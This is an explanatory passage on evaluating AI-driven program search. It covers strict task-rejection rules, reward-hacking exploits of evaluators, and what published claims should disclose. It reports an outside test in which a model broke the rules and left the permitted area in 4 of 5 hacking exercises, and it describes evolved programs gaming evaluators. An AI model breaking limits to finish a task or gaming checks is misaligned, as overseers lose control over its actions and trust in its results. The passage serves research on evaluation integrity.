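Reflection AI also rejects tasks very readily. In one review of software tasks, a model assesses each of three criteria three times, and the company rejects the task if any of the nine answers is negative. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a sound task, the review would reject 61% of sound tasks. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated answers from one model tend to agree. A company can generate more tasks to replace the sound ones it rejects, but a scientist who applied the same rule to a single surprising result could lose a genuine discovery.

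The report doesn't compare exploit rates with and without these checks, so their effect is unknown. It does include an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, which showed that the finished model will still break rules to finish a task. In hacking exercises that the model could solve only by leaving the permitted area, it left in 4 of 5 attempts. It never left when it could solve the exercise within the rules.

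### What a published claim should disclose

Readers can judge a surprising result only if they know how the researchers found and tested it. A published claim should state:

- how many searches the researchers ran, how many candidates each one scored, and how they chose the winner
- what the search cost, and what the baseline cost
- which checks they ran, in what order, and which ones the search could learn from
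- how often they used the held-back check
- which exploits they found, how they changed the evaluator, and whether they scored everything again afterwards
- whether the baseline went through the same checks
- which causes of a false high score they haven't ruled out

The amount of computation matters because a method can win just by using more of it. Oved and colleagues found that each program from an evolutionary search took about six times as many tokens as one that a model wrote from scratch. Once the researchers had removed the exploits and matched the number of tokens, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

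Researchers should also report exploits that failed, because an attempt that fails on one evaluator might succeed on another. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking in code, labels attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) is a good example of disclosure. It describes evolving programs that decide which stored information a language model should keep when memory is limited, and it reports two exploits. The evaluator hadn't checked that programs kept the permitted number of items, so the researchers added that check, corrected the affected programs and reran them. In another search, they discarded a later program as an exploit and reported an earlier one as the main result. They also say this result comes from a single search, so they can't tell whether it is repeatable or lucky.
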